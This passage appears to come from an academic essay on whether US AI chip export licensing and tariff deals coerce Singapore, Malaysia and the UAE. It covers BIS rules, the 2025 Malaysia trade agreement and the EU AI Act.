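Chips that need an export licence don't ship until an official approves the sale, so the American government rarely needs to threaten to cut anyone off. Its officials can delay an application or ask for something before approving it.

### How a licence becomes leverage

The exporter, usually a chip designer such as Nvidia or a company that builds servers, applies for the licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides after consulting other departments, and its answer depends heavily on where the buyer is. BIS sorts countries into groups, including A:5 for close partners and D:5 for countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. A government that wants its companies to get chips quickly has to satisfy American officials, although it isn't a party to the application.

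Officials can attach conditions to a licence. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, on conditions that included independent testing in the United States. Officials can also delay a licence. A company that has borrowed 200 million dollars at 8% to build a data centre pays 8 million in interest if it waits six months for the chips, and it will complain to its government.

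A foreign government can't always tell whom it has to persuade. When BIS (2026) announced its November 2026 rule, it added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took the remark as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue it. If so, a minister who reaches an understanding with one department can't be sure that the others will honour it.

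### Country tiers and large orders

The Biden administration made the first attempt to set terms for the whole world in its last week, when it published the diffusion rule as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to every country and then relaxed it by tier. Companies in 18 allies and partners could buy the chips without a licence, as the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain, and countries under an arms embargo got none of the new exemptions. All other countries, including Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, were in a middle tier.

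The Biden administration proposed to let a middle-tier country import roughly 50,000 H100-class chips up to 2027, not counting some exempt small orders and approved data centres. The country's government could double that number by signing an arrangement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security. The second 50,000 chips were an offer compared with the cap, but the cap itself was new. Singapore had been able to buy as many chips as it could pay for, so from its point of view the administration was proposing to restrict its access and restore part of it in return for signing.

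Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

In early 2026 American officials drafted a different scheme, under which the largest orders would have depended on investment in American data centres and on security assurances. Security assurances address a danger that the chips themselves create, because a careless buyer might let them reach a hostile army. Investment in an American data centre does nothing to stop a chip in Abu Dhabi or Jakarta from being diverted. Justice O'Connor's objection to the federal drinking age, that the condition has little to do with the thing supplied, therefore applies to the investment requirement. Nvidia could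 answer that a seller may set whatever terms it likes, but the American government isn't selling the chips. It is demanding investment in exchange for permission to sell them, and it justifies the permission requirement by security.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its replacement on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) dealt with a gap in the earlier controls, which stopped Chinese companies from importing the best American chips but let them rent time on the same chips in someone else's data centre. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the result was that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips as BIS tightened its controls on China.

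The new control covers data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a Group D:5 country. The unit combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations:

performance of one chip = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

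An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations per second, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold of 12 million units equals about 760 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a similar estimate of 750. The threshold is low compared with the tens of thousands of such chips that AI companies use to train their largest models.

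An operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading the work over several buildings, because BIS counts linked data centres together, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. If a data centre's operator won't say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows who they are. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempts only one type of work, which is running systems that recommend products or content. Legal 500 notes that BIS will review applications case by case but has not explained what it will look for.

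BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the end customer is, because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. A Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor therefore needs a licence for the same chip that an American-owned one there can import without one. BIS could defend the exemption by arguing that it can punish an American parent directly, though Malaysian operators may reasonably point out that it also helps their American competitors.

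The part that most resembles a threat is the Commerce Department's warning to governments that it will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" and will consider import restrictions, further licence requirements, a lower place in the country groups, and blacklisting of the companies involved. BIS did not define tolerating evasion in this warning. It might mean ignoring smugglers, or failing to enforce American rules as strictly as Washington would like.

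The expected baseline should include renting computing power to Chinese companies, because an operator that followed BIS's earlier advice had good grounds to expect such rentals to continue. According to WilmerHale, BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access, which it would hardly have needed if it already had that power. In the preamble to the new rule, however, BIS took the position that its 2023 controls had always covered chips used mainly for a Chinese company's remote computing. Even if a court accepts that reading of the 2023 wording, the rentals should stay in the baseline.

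### Singapore and Malaysia respond

Singapore's ministries replied within a day that they were studying the measure and asking American officials how to secure "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, also quotes the government as saying it does "not condone" companies that use their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws.

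On 17 November, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but that it acts against businesses that use the country to evade them and can help American officials carry out checks there. According to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, which reports his remarks, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only about 1% of the chips were used there and most of the rest never entered the country. These figures explain why Wong thought the country could manage the effect on that trade, but he worried more about local companies and data centres. The same day, his digital minister, Josephine Teo, agreed with the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, to work on practical arrangements for continued access.

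Malaysia objected less, although it had more to lose. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centres should comply, although he didn't yet know how the rules would affect individual companies' financing. A week later, the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg that "we will comply" with whatever the relevant country decides and that he expected the two sides to find common ground. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that Malaysia promised to tell data centres not to host or serve companies on the American blacklist. However, Malaysia disputed the United States' description of three of those companies as Malaysian, saying that only two were.

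Neither Singapore nor Malaysia argued publicly that the United States had no right to make the rule. The Dutch have made roughly that argument about the MATCH Act. But the Netherlands has ASML and can hurt the United States in return, while Singapore and Malaysia mostly buy American chips or handle them in transit to other buyers.

### The Emirates' bargain

The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, negotiated its own terms. Since late 2023, the United States had required licences to export advanced chips there, partly because American officials feared that the technology would reach China. They worried most about G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that used Chinese equipment and held stakes in Chinese companies. In December 2023 its chief executive said that the company would phase out its Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42 then sold its Chinese stakes, and in April 2024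 Microsoft invested 1.5 billion dollars in it.

In May 2025 President Trump visited Abu Dhabi, and the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a framework for cooperation on AI. The UAE promised to prevent diversion of American technology and to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it would build at home. Two months earlier it had pledged to invest 1.4 trillion dollars in the American economy over ten years, an average of 140 billion a year, or about a quarter of the UAE's annual output.

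The sacrifice is smaller than the sums invested, because investors expect their money back with a profit and Emirati funds would have put much of it into America anyway. The UAE gives up the difference between what the money earns in America and what it would have earned elsewhere, plus whatever freedom the funds lost. The concession on China was also limited. G42 cut ties with Chinese technology companies, but the UAE as a whole kept trading with China on a very large scale.

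Press reports in 2025 described a preliminary understanding that would, in return, let the Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. The diffusion rule would have capped the country at about 50,000 over more than two years. The formal reward came in July 2026, when BIS (2026) moved the Emirates out of two groups of concern and into Group A:5. The Emirati government and approved companies can now receive advanced chips without a licence. They also gained easier access to military items, some satellites, and equipment for oil and gas, desalination and civil nuclear power.

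Other buyers in the Emirates still need a licence for the chips, though BIS now presumes it will approve applications. Chips can ship without a licence only if every end user is on an official list, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026). The government in Abu Dhabi has therefore won better treatment more for named organisations than for the country as a whole, and BIS can presumably remove names from the list.

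It is hard to tell how much of the reward was for AI controls. The official reasons listed by Baker McKenzie include the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its help during an American operation called Epic Fury, its commitment to effective export controls, and commercial ties. *US to 'significantly upgrade' UAE's export status in recognition of defence partnership* (Combs, 2026) puts the defence relationship first. If the military help was decisive, another country could offer the same investments and safeguards and get much less.

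The bargain also didn't stop the rules from changing. The data-centre control of November 2026, which came four months after the UAE's promotion, also applies to approved Emirati companies. Each needs a licence to rent more than 12 million units of computing power to Chinese firms. Chatham House had warned of this kind of dependence when it criticised the AI Action Plan.

### What the Emirates could have done instead

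The United Arab Emirates could have tried to buy Chinese chips, though these were scarce and legally risky, or rented computing power abroad. It could also have invested in data centres in friendly countries, as it had agreed to do in France in February 2025, in a project worth 30 to 50 billion euros. Or it could have kept applying for licences one at a time and built more slowly.

None of these alternatives would have given Abu Dhabi one of the world's largest AI centres. But an oil exporter with sovereign funds worth well over a trillion dollars would have kept its hospitals and power stations running without one, so the alternatives were acceptable by Olsaretti's standard. Emirati leaders may sincerely believe that AI is their country's future after oil, and they may be right. If so, refusing would have been a poor strategy but still an acceptable option.

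American forces are stationed in the Emirates, and a government that feels exposed to Iran may worry that refusing a request about chips would put its military protection at risk. If Emirati leaders had that fear, the acceptable alternatives above would be irrelevant. The official reasons for the upgrade make the connection plausible, but they don't show that anyone tied protection to the chip deal.

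### The verdicts on the three countries

In spring 2025, the United Arab Emirates could expect a slow supply of chips under licence. Refusing the framework would have left that supply unchanged, so the framework was an offer. It looks like a threat only when compared with the position before 2023, when the country could buy chips freely. The 2025 position is the better baseline because the United States would very probably have imposed the 2023 licences even if it had expected to get nothing for easing them. The same requirement covered around 40 countries, most of which were never going to finance American data centres.

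Judged against the moral baseline, the demand for safeguards was an offer. The United States had a real security reason to withhold chips from a company with close Chinese ties, and it could fairly ask the company to cut them. The demand for investment is harder to defend. If the safeguards made the exports safe, the security reason no longer applied, and the United States had no other obvious ground under the GATT for blocking the sale. Demanding investment on top of adequate safeguards comes close to charging the Emirates for something they already had a claim to.

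The warning to Singapore and Malaysia is a proposal, because the penalties depend on how the two governments behave. BIS imposed the licence requirement immediately, whatever they did, so that wasn't a proposal. The requirement left them worse off than they expected, and they may have a complaint about it, but nobody asked them to agree to anything.

The warning is a threat to both countries when measured against the expected baseline. Whether it is also a threat against the moral baseline depends on the penalty. If a government lets smugglers send chips to China, the United States can reasonably stop supplying the chips, much as a pharmacist can stop selling to a customer who resells the pills. But import restrictions on furniture or rubber gloves would break American tariff commitments, unless the United States could justify them on security grounds. Singapore has an additional claim because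 its free-trade agreement with the United States, in force since 2004, promises its goods duty-free entry, though that agreement also has a security exception.

An estimate by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, only partly shows whether the two countries could have refused, because it covers the effect of the new rule, and refusing to cooperate could reduce growth by more. CIMB estimated that the rule could cut Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in its worst case, which assumed six months of disruption to data centres and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. Malaysia's economy grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026, so it could bear even several times that loss.

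The investment figures give a rough ceiling on Malaysia's loss from chip restrictions. In the first nine months of 2026, the country approved data-centre and cloud projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit, or about 8% of its GDP over that period. Losing all of that investment would hurt, but the loss from chip restrictions alone would be well below 8%, because the approved money has not yet been spent, much of it would go on imported servers, and American-owned data centres could keep importing chips without a licence. Import restrictions could add a lot to the loss, but the warning is too vague to estimate how much.

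Singapore uses few of the chips it buys on paper, and its companies can rent computing power from American providers. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, expects firms that rent to be less affected by the changes than telecoms companies and research institutes that want to own their chips. Renting is acceptable for most purposes, but it increases the dependence that gave the United States its leverage.

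| | Emirates, 2025 framework | Singapore, 2026 warning | Malaysia, 2026 warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected baseline | Offer | Threat | Threat |
| Moral baseline | Offer on safeguards, doubtful on investment | Threat if the penalty falls on unrelated trade | Threat if the penalty falls on unrelated trade |
| Could it refuse? | Yes, unless it feared for its protection | Very likely | Probably, at a higher cost |

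So the three states differ more in what they faced than in whether they could have refused. All three probably acted voluntarily in Olsaretti's sense. Malaysia is the least certain case, because more of its growth depends on data centres and its ministers gave in fastest. But their speed is only weak evidence that they had no choice. The government may have thought that complying would cost little, and CIMB's estimate suggests that it was right.

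### Complying with a rule and endorsing it

A Malaysian data centre that buys Nvidia chips has to follow American rules or risk losing its supply, whatever its government thinks. When a minister tells such companies to comply, he may be giving them sensible business advice. Malaysia's answer doesn't amount to support for the rule, because he hasn't said that it is fair or that Malaysia would have written it.

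Outsiders therefore learn very little from compliance, since a government that disliked the rule would probably give its companies the same advice.

A government that changes its own law goes further. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or transship advanced American AI chips. Its own officials can now stop a shipment, and the requirement remains in force even if the United States stops pressing for it. But Malaysia acted soon after reports that the United States was planning restrictions on it, so even this may have been an attempt to avoid them.

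Wong distinguished more carefully than his neighbours between helping with inspections and enforcing American controls. Doing the first but not the second lets Singapore protect its reputation without taking responsibility for the policy. Singapore's record supports the claim that it had its own reasons. Its police and customs began investigating several companies in February 2025 over suspected false declarations about servers. One was Megaspeed, a cloud company later accused of diverting chips to China. American officials checked Megaspeed's site that June, well before the new rule. A country that lives on trade has good reason to punish false paperwork, but a Singaporean official could oppose fraud for that reason and still think the American controls are a mistake.

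The United Arab Emirates came closest to endorsing the controls, since it committed to effective export controls and accepted a public reward for doing so. But the reward was large, and we don't know whether it would keep the safeguards if the United States dropped its demands about China.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

All these controls serve American policy towards China and other rivals. The proposed Secure Chips Agreement would use the same leverage for AI safety, with access to advanced chips drawing states into a safety regime whether or not they had first agreed to it. A treaty that needs everyone's signature can fail if a few governments refuse, and those may be the ones whose AI developers take the most risks. A regime that works through chips would still reach them, provided that they couldn't get the chips elsewhere.

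The November rule applies to chips even after delivery. If a foreign data centre later begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner needs American permission for chips already in the building, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A safety regime could use the same method, for example by requiring a licence to train a model above a certain size.

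Nuclear energy offers an older precedent. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members have generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to any country that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognize as a nuclear-weapon state, unless that country accepts international inspection of all its nuclear facilities. India refused and went without most foreign supplies for years. In 2008 the group gave it an exemption, largely because the United States wanted one. Supplier conditions can therefore put real pressure on a state while still leaving it able to refuse, and suppliers may relax them for a friendly country.

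Buying AI chips that come with safety rules could count as voluntary agreement to those rules for one state but not for another. John Locke argued in 1689 that people consent to a government by using what it provides, even by travelling on its roads. David Hume replied in 1748 that we might as well say that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he would have to jump into the sea to leave. Locke's argument fits a state that knows the rules before it first buys chips, while Hume's objection fits a state whose hospitals and banks already run on the chips when the suppliers announce new terms.

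The fairness of the terms also depends on how many suppliers take part. If one country imposes the safety rules, others may buy from its competitors. If every maker of advanced chips joins, as the regime requires to work, there is nobody else to buy from. Zimmerman's objection then becomes serious, because the suppliers would be acting together to remove the alternative and then setting conditions for the only option left. Wider participation therefore makes the regime more effective but also makes it harder to argue that states consented to it.

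A defender can answer that the regime doesn't need consent, because nobody has a right to run dangerous experiments on everyone else. On the moral baseline, a supplier that denies chips to a reckless developer withholds nothing it owes. This is a strong argument for rules that prevent serious harm to others. It doesn't justify other conditions suppliers might add, such as a duty to invest in their data centres or to stop trading with their rivals, and the draft of early 2026 suggests that suppliers would be strongly tempted to add them.

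The suppliers could avoid some of the damage to consent by giving existing customers several years' notice, letting buyers vote on changes to the rules, and setting the thresholds high enough that a government could run its tax office and hospitals without joining. A state that bought chips for very large models under those terms would have had a real choice. But a buyer's vote would be worth little if the suppliers could still cut off any state that voted against them.

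## Access to markets as the condition

The United States can use access to its market to put pressure on almost every country, because almost every country sells something there, whereas a chip supplier can put pressure only on countries that need chips. In October 2025 Malaysia promised to align with American export controls in an agreement that was mainly about tariffs on ordinary goods. Five months later its trade minister called the agreement void, but by November 2026 he was insisting on the tariff rate it contained.

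### From a 24% tariff to an agreement

On 2 April 2025 President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on national emergencies, to impose "reciprocal" tariffs on nearly all of America's trading partners, on top of normal duties. Malaysia's rate was 24%. Stock's *Malaysia and the United States* gives 47%, but that was the White House's estimate of the barriers American goods faced in Malaysia. In the order imposing the tariffs, Trump said he might lower the rate for countries that opened their markets and aligned with the United States on economic and national security, so he was inviting concessions on security from the start. In July he threatened Malaysia with 25%, then settled on 19% from August.

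Malaysian goods therefore already faced a 19% tariff when Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October. In a fact sheet, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, the Office of the United States Trade Representative wrote that the United States would "maintain" that rate. The new benefit for Malaysia was a zero reciprocal rate on 1,711 product categories. These made up about 12% of its exports to the United States, according to the economist Tham Siew Yean in Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs*. In return, Malaysia agreed to cut duties on American goods, to facilitate about 70 billion dollars of investment in the United States over ten years, and to cooperate on economic and national security.

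A week later, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) wrote in its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) that if Malaysia had refused the agreement, the tariff would have returned to 24% or gone higher, perhaps to 50%, with no exemptions. MITI also feared a separate tariff on semiconductors, of which Malaysia sold 56.2 billion ringgit's worth to the United States in 2024. The reciprocal tariff didn't cover semiconductors, but American officials were considering a tariff on them under another law.

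### How far the clauses reach AI chips

Article 5.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025) requires Malaysia to align its rules with "all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to stop its companies from weakening those controls or backfilling. The agreement's main text does not mention AI or semiconductors, but the clause covers American controls on advanced AI chips because they are unilateral. Three months earlier, the White House's AI Action Plan had used the word "backfill" and named secondary tariffs as a possible penalty.

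The words "in force" could mean the controls that existed on the day of signing or whatever controls exist at any given time. The American ban on selling the best AI chips to China already existed when Anwar signed in October 2025, so Malaysia would have to align with it on either reading. Only the second reading covers the November 2026 rule, which limits how much computing power data centres can rent to Chinese companies. On that reading, Malaysia would have to help restrict a business that its own data centres depend on.

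MITI took a narrower view, telling the public that Malaysia would "merely" cooperate on sensitive technology and that Malaysian law would govern how it did so. It didn't mention the wording on unilateral controls. The treaty does say that Malaysia will act "through its domestic regulatory process", but that phrase most naturally describes how Malaysia must align, rather than letting it decide whether to. The wording on the Entity List is softer, since Malaysia must cooperate "with a view to restricting" its citizens' dealings with listed companies, and only in a manner consistent with its own laws.

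Malaysia's permit requirement of July 2025 already covered advanced American AI chips. The new commitment added chipmaking tools and anything else the United States controls alone. A Malaysian company that sold a Chinese factory the parts an American toolmaker could no longer deliver would be backfilling, even if the parts contained no American technology.

Article 5.1 covers imports. If the United States restricts goods from a third country on economic or national security grounds and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt a measure "with equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable for doing so. MITI concluded that Malaysia need not act if its own interests are unaffected, because the clause concerns a "shared" security concern. That is a fair reading of "shared", but the article doesn't specify who decides whether a concern is shared. If the United States taxed or banned Chinese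 servers, the two governments could disagree about whether Malaysia had to follow.

Another clause limits the AI controls Malaysia could adopt for itself. Under Article 3.4, it may not make American companies hand over source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business. Malaysia therefore couldn't require every American developer to submit a model's code before selling the model there, though a regulator could still demand the code for a specific investigation or inspection.

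Malaysia got no promise of chips in return. The treaty says only that the United States "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it administers export controls. Thirteen months after the signing, BIS added Malaysia to the countries that need a licence for advanced chips.

### Whether Malaysia faced a threat and could refuse it

Before April 2025, most Malaysian goods entered the United States at low or zero tariff rates. Compared with those rates, the proposal was a threat, because both the 19% rate Malaysia faced by August and the 24% rate it risked by not signing were worse. Compared with the 19% rate, the proposal was mixed, because Malaysia would receive exemptions if it signed and face a higher rate if it didn't. The proposal was an offer only if Malaysia would have faced a rate of 24% or more without it.

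The tariffs were far above the maximum rates the United States had committed to, so the moral baseline also points to a threat, unless the American reading of the WTO's security exception is right.

The fair baseline also depends on whether Trump would have imposed the tariff without hoping for concessions, which seems true of some parts of it but not others. He kept the 19% rate on most goods after Malaysia signed, so he evidently wanted that tariff for its own sake. The zero rates and the threat of a return to 24% were more likely bargaining tools.

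A rough calculation shows what refusing might have cost. Malaysia exported 198.65 billion ringgit of goods to the United States in 2024, or about 142 billion without semiconductors. The exempt products were worth about 24 billion. If trade had stayed the same:

extra duty from refusing = 24% × 142 − 19% × (142 − 24) ≈ 34 − 22 = 12 billion ringgit

This is about 0.6% of Malaysia's output of 1.9 trillion ringgit, and American buyers would have paid part of it. In MITI's worse scenario, a 50% rate would have added about 49 billion ringgit in duty, or 2.5% of output, though much of the trade would have stopped before anyone paid it. Losing all semiconductor sales to the United States would have removed another 56 billion, or 2.9%. Together these losses are about as large as the fall in Malaysia's output in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. The total exaggerates the damage, since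 Malaysian exports contain many imported parts and companies could have found some buyers elsewhere, but a tariff can last longer than a one-year recession.

So Malaysia could probably have refused, but its case is less certain than that of any country facing the chip controls. On Olsaretti's account, its ministers' beliefs also matter. If they really expected a 50% tariff and the collapse of the semiconductor industry, they may have agreed because they thought refusal would ruin many of their citizens. But MITI was defending a deal its government had just signed, so it had a reason to make the alternative sound as bad as possible. India faced a 50% American tariff for several months from August 2025 while it negotiated.

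The exit clause reduced what Malaysia was giving up, since either side can terminate the agreement with 180 days' notice. But a government that signed to avoid a tariff would presumably face it again on leaving. The agreement expressly allows the United States to end the deal and restore the April 2025 rate if Malaysia makes a trade agreement with another country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" and consultations fail.

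### The Supreme Court ruling and what followed

On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The American Society of International Law notes in its summary that the Constitution gives Congress the power to levy taxes and duties. The ruling removed the legal basis for both the 24% and the 19% tariff rates.

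The Trump administration soon found other laws to use. It first imposed a 10% tariff on goods from nearly everywhere under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows such a tariff for 150 days. It then turned to Section 301 of the same act, under which the Trade Representative can act against a country after finding that its practices are unreasonable and burden American commerce. On 11 March, the Trade Representative's office opened investigations into excess manufacturing capacity in Malaysia and 15 other economies (USTR, 2026). The next day it began another into forced labour, covering 60 economies.

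Johari Abdul Ghani, Malaysia's trade minister since December, told reporters in mid-March that the agreement was "null and void" rather than on hold, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Johari confirms Malaysia-US trade deal nullified*. He said the Supreme Court had required the United States to give reasons for its tariffs. That was a loose account of the ruling, which found that the emergency law didn't let the president impose tariffs for any reason. The next day Johari seemed to retreat, saying that Malaysia hadn't heard from the United States about any cancellation. Fulcrum reports that American officials were confident their bilateral deals remained valid.

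Johari had little to cancel, because Malaysia had never ratified the agreement, which takes effect 60 days after both governments confirm in writing that they have completed their legal procedures. Tham argues that the security clauses don't depend on IEEPA and arguably survive the ruling, and that Washington could use the modification clause to replace the old tariffs with others. But that clause only lets a government request changes, and both sides must agree to any amendment in writing.

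On 24 July the United States imposed a 10% tariff on Malaysian goods after the forced-labour investigation. VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%* reports that this was still the only one of the new tariffs in effect at the end of November. The tariff may not last, because importers have challenged it at the Court of International Trade, which heard the case in September.

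On 25 November the Trade Representative proposed a tariff of up to 18% as part of the investigation into excess capacity. According to Malaysiakini's *US proposes tariffs of up to 18pct on Malaysian goods*, he would consider up to 25% if he found the consultations and Malaysia's commitments under the 2025 agreement unsatisfactory. Those commitments include the clause on export controls, although the official complaint is about factories, subsidies and labour protections. He is not obliged to consider the export clause, but a Malaysian minister would be wise to assume that he might.

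Johari replied the next day that Malaysia had signed before anyone else, "and you promised us a 19% tariff rate" (The Straits Times, *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027*). He wanted the additional tariffs, including the 10% for forced labour, to total no more than 19%.

The proposal may already meet his demand, depending on what it means by making the 18% "net of" existing Section 301 tariffs. If the total can't exceed 18%, the proposal would add 8 points to Malaysia's present 10%, leaving the total slightly below 19%. If the 18% is added to the existing tariff, the total would be 28%. Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) warns that the official notices contain no formula or worked example. Companies and governments can comment until 5 January 2027, a hearing begins on 25 January, and Malaysian officials expect a final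 rate by the end of March.

### Why Malaysia called the agreement void

| Date | American tariff on most Malaysian goods | Malaysia's position |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 19%, with 24% or more threatened | Signs |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | 19% | Wants to renegotiate |
| March 2026 | 10%, with investigations under way | "Null and void" |
| November 2026 | 10%, with 18% to 25% proposed | Claims the promised 19% |

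The tariff ruling is much weaker evidence of what a government wanted than the Medicaid ruling in *NFIB*, which removed only the penalty for refusing. Malaysia's penalty for refusing was an IEEPA tariff, and its reward for agreeing was relief from that tariff, so the 2026 ruling removed both. A government that had signed under duress would now want to leave, but so would one that had freely exchanged its export policy for a lower tariff and then found that countries without a deal were paying 10% too.

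Some evidence suggests that Malaysia signed reluctantly. In November 2025, months before the ruling, MITI described the agreement as a response to unilateral American tariffs and pointed out that Malaysia hadn't initiated it, according to The Vibes' *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront* (2025). The minister who negotiated the deal admitted before leaving office that it was lopsided, Stock writes. In December, Johari talked of renegotiating, as did Anwar in January. But people often reluctantly accept bargains they could have refused.

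Johari said the ruling had removed the basis of the deal. He did not argue that pressure had made the agreement invalid from the beginning, though the protests at home about sovereignty would have made that argument popular. His later insistence on the 19% suggests that he cared most about the tariff. He would have had trouble relying on the agreement a few months later if he thought Malaysia had never validly agreed to it.

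The lost benefit is therefore the better explanation for what happened in March, but it doesn't show that Malaysia signed voluntarily in October. Ministers may have agreed only because of the threatened tariff and then lost interest when the Court removed it. The table fits this account rather well, since Malaysia valued the agreement most when it expected to face a high tariff otherwise.

The claim to 19% is also weaker than Johari made it sound. The United States promised a 19% reciprocal rate, but under Article 7.4 the agreement does not prevent either side "from imposing additional tariffs to remedy unfair trade practices" or to protect its security.

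So far, the proposed rates don't support the view of the economist Geoffrey Williams, reported by VietnamPlus, that Malaysia damaged its own position by retreating from the agreement. Crowell & Moring list the same 18%, with the same alternative of 25%, for Cambodia, Indonesia and Thailand, none of which had called its deal void. The United States may still punish Malaysia when it sets the final rate.

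For countries that hadn't signed an agreement, the new proposals openly set a higher tariff if they refused than if they signed. Singapore's rate would be up to 20% without an agreement and 10% with one, despite its existing free-trade agreement with the United States. India's rates would be 25% and 17%, and Vietnam's 35% and 20%. If Singapore's agreement copied Malaysia's clause on export controls, Singapore would have to align with controls that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says it does not enforce.

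### A threat the president had no power to make

The tariffs behind Malaysia's agreement were illegal in the United States, but that does not change the comparison with the expected baseline. American customs officers were collecting the tariffs, so Malaysia would have been worse off if it had refused, at least until the ruling.

It does affect how much a careful government should have paid for relief. Two lower courts had already ruled against the tariffs when Anwar signed, and the Supreme Court was due to hear the case ten days later. Let *q* be the probability that the justices would strike the tariffs down and that everyone would then pay the same replacement rate. Leaving the exemptions aside:

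expected gain from signing = (24 − 19) × (1 − *q*) = 5 × (1 − *q*) percentage points

If *q* was 0.5, signing was worth 2.5 percentage points of tariff instead of 5. If the agreement had been in force, Malaysia's promises would still have applied after the ruling, so it made sense to sign and delay ratification. It is unclear whether Malaysia planned this. MPs from Anwar's party called for a halt to ratification only after the ruling.

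American law on who may set tariffs also has little bearing on what America owes Malaysia. A shop assistant who doubles a price without permission wrongs the shop's owner, but whether he wrongs the customer depends on what the shop had promised. Trump took a power that belongs to Congress. If Congress had passed the same 24% tariff, it would have been legal in the United States but would still have exceeded American commitments at the WTO. The tariff's illegality under American law is therefore not what makes it a threat on the moral baseline.

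It could still give Malaysia a further complaint. American officials negotiated as if the president could carry out the threat, and Malaysia made concessions partly because of that. A company that paid to settle a lawsuit would likewise feel cheated if it learned that the other side had no right to sue. But the company could have asked a lawyer first, and Malaysia's officials could read about the court cases, which were widely reported.

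The ruling changed how the United States can make such threats more than it reduced US leverage. According to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*, the new proposals and the forced-labour tariffs effectively replace the tariffs the Court struck down. The proposed rates also resemble those in the old deals. For example, the 15% rate proposed for the European Union matches the ceiling in its 2025 Joint Statement with the United States. However, a president using IEEPA could announce a tariff one day and change it the next week. Under Section 301, by contrast, his officials must investigate, publish findings and hear objections, which gives the other country several months to look for other buyers and allies.

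### The EU AI Act

The European Union also uses access to its market to spread AI controls, but it makes its demands of companies. The AI Act, which it adopted in 2024, applies to any company that sells an AI system or model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It also applies to some systems that run abroad if people in the EU use the results. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The EU can fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

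The EU doesn't promise Malaysia or any other government anything for passing a law like the act, or threaten to punish it for declining. A Malaysian company can follow the act's rules without committing its government to anything, or sell elsewhere if it dislikes them. European companies must follow the same rules, so it is hard to claim that foreign companies have a right to easier terms.

The law professor Anu Bradford has described how such rules spread anyway, in what she calls the "Brussels effect". A company that has already changed its product for Europe may find it cheaper to sell the same version everywhere. It may then ask its own government to adopt the European rule, so that its local competitors bear the same cost. This puts the government under pressure, but mostly from its own companies, and it can refuse their request.

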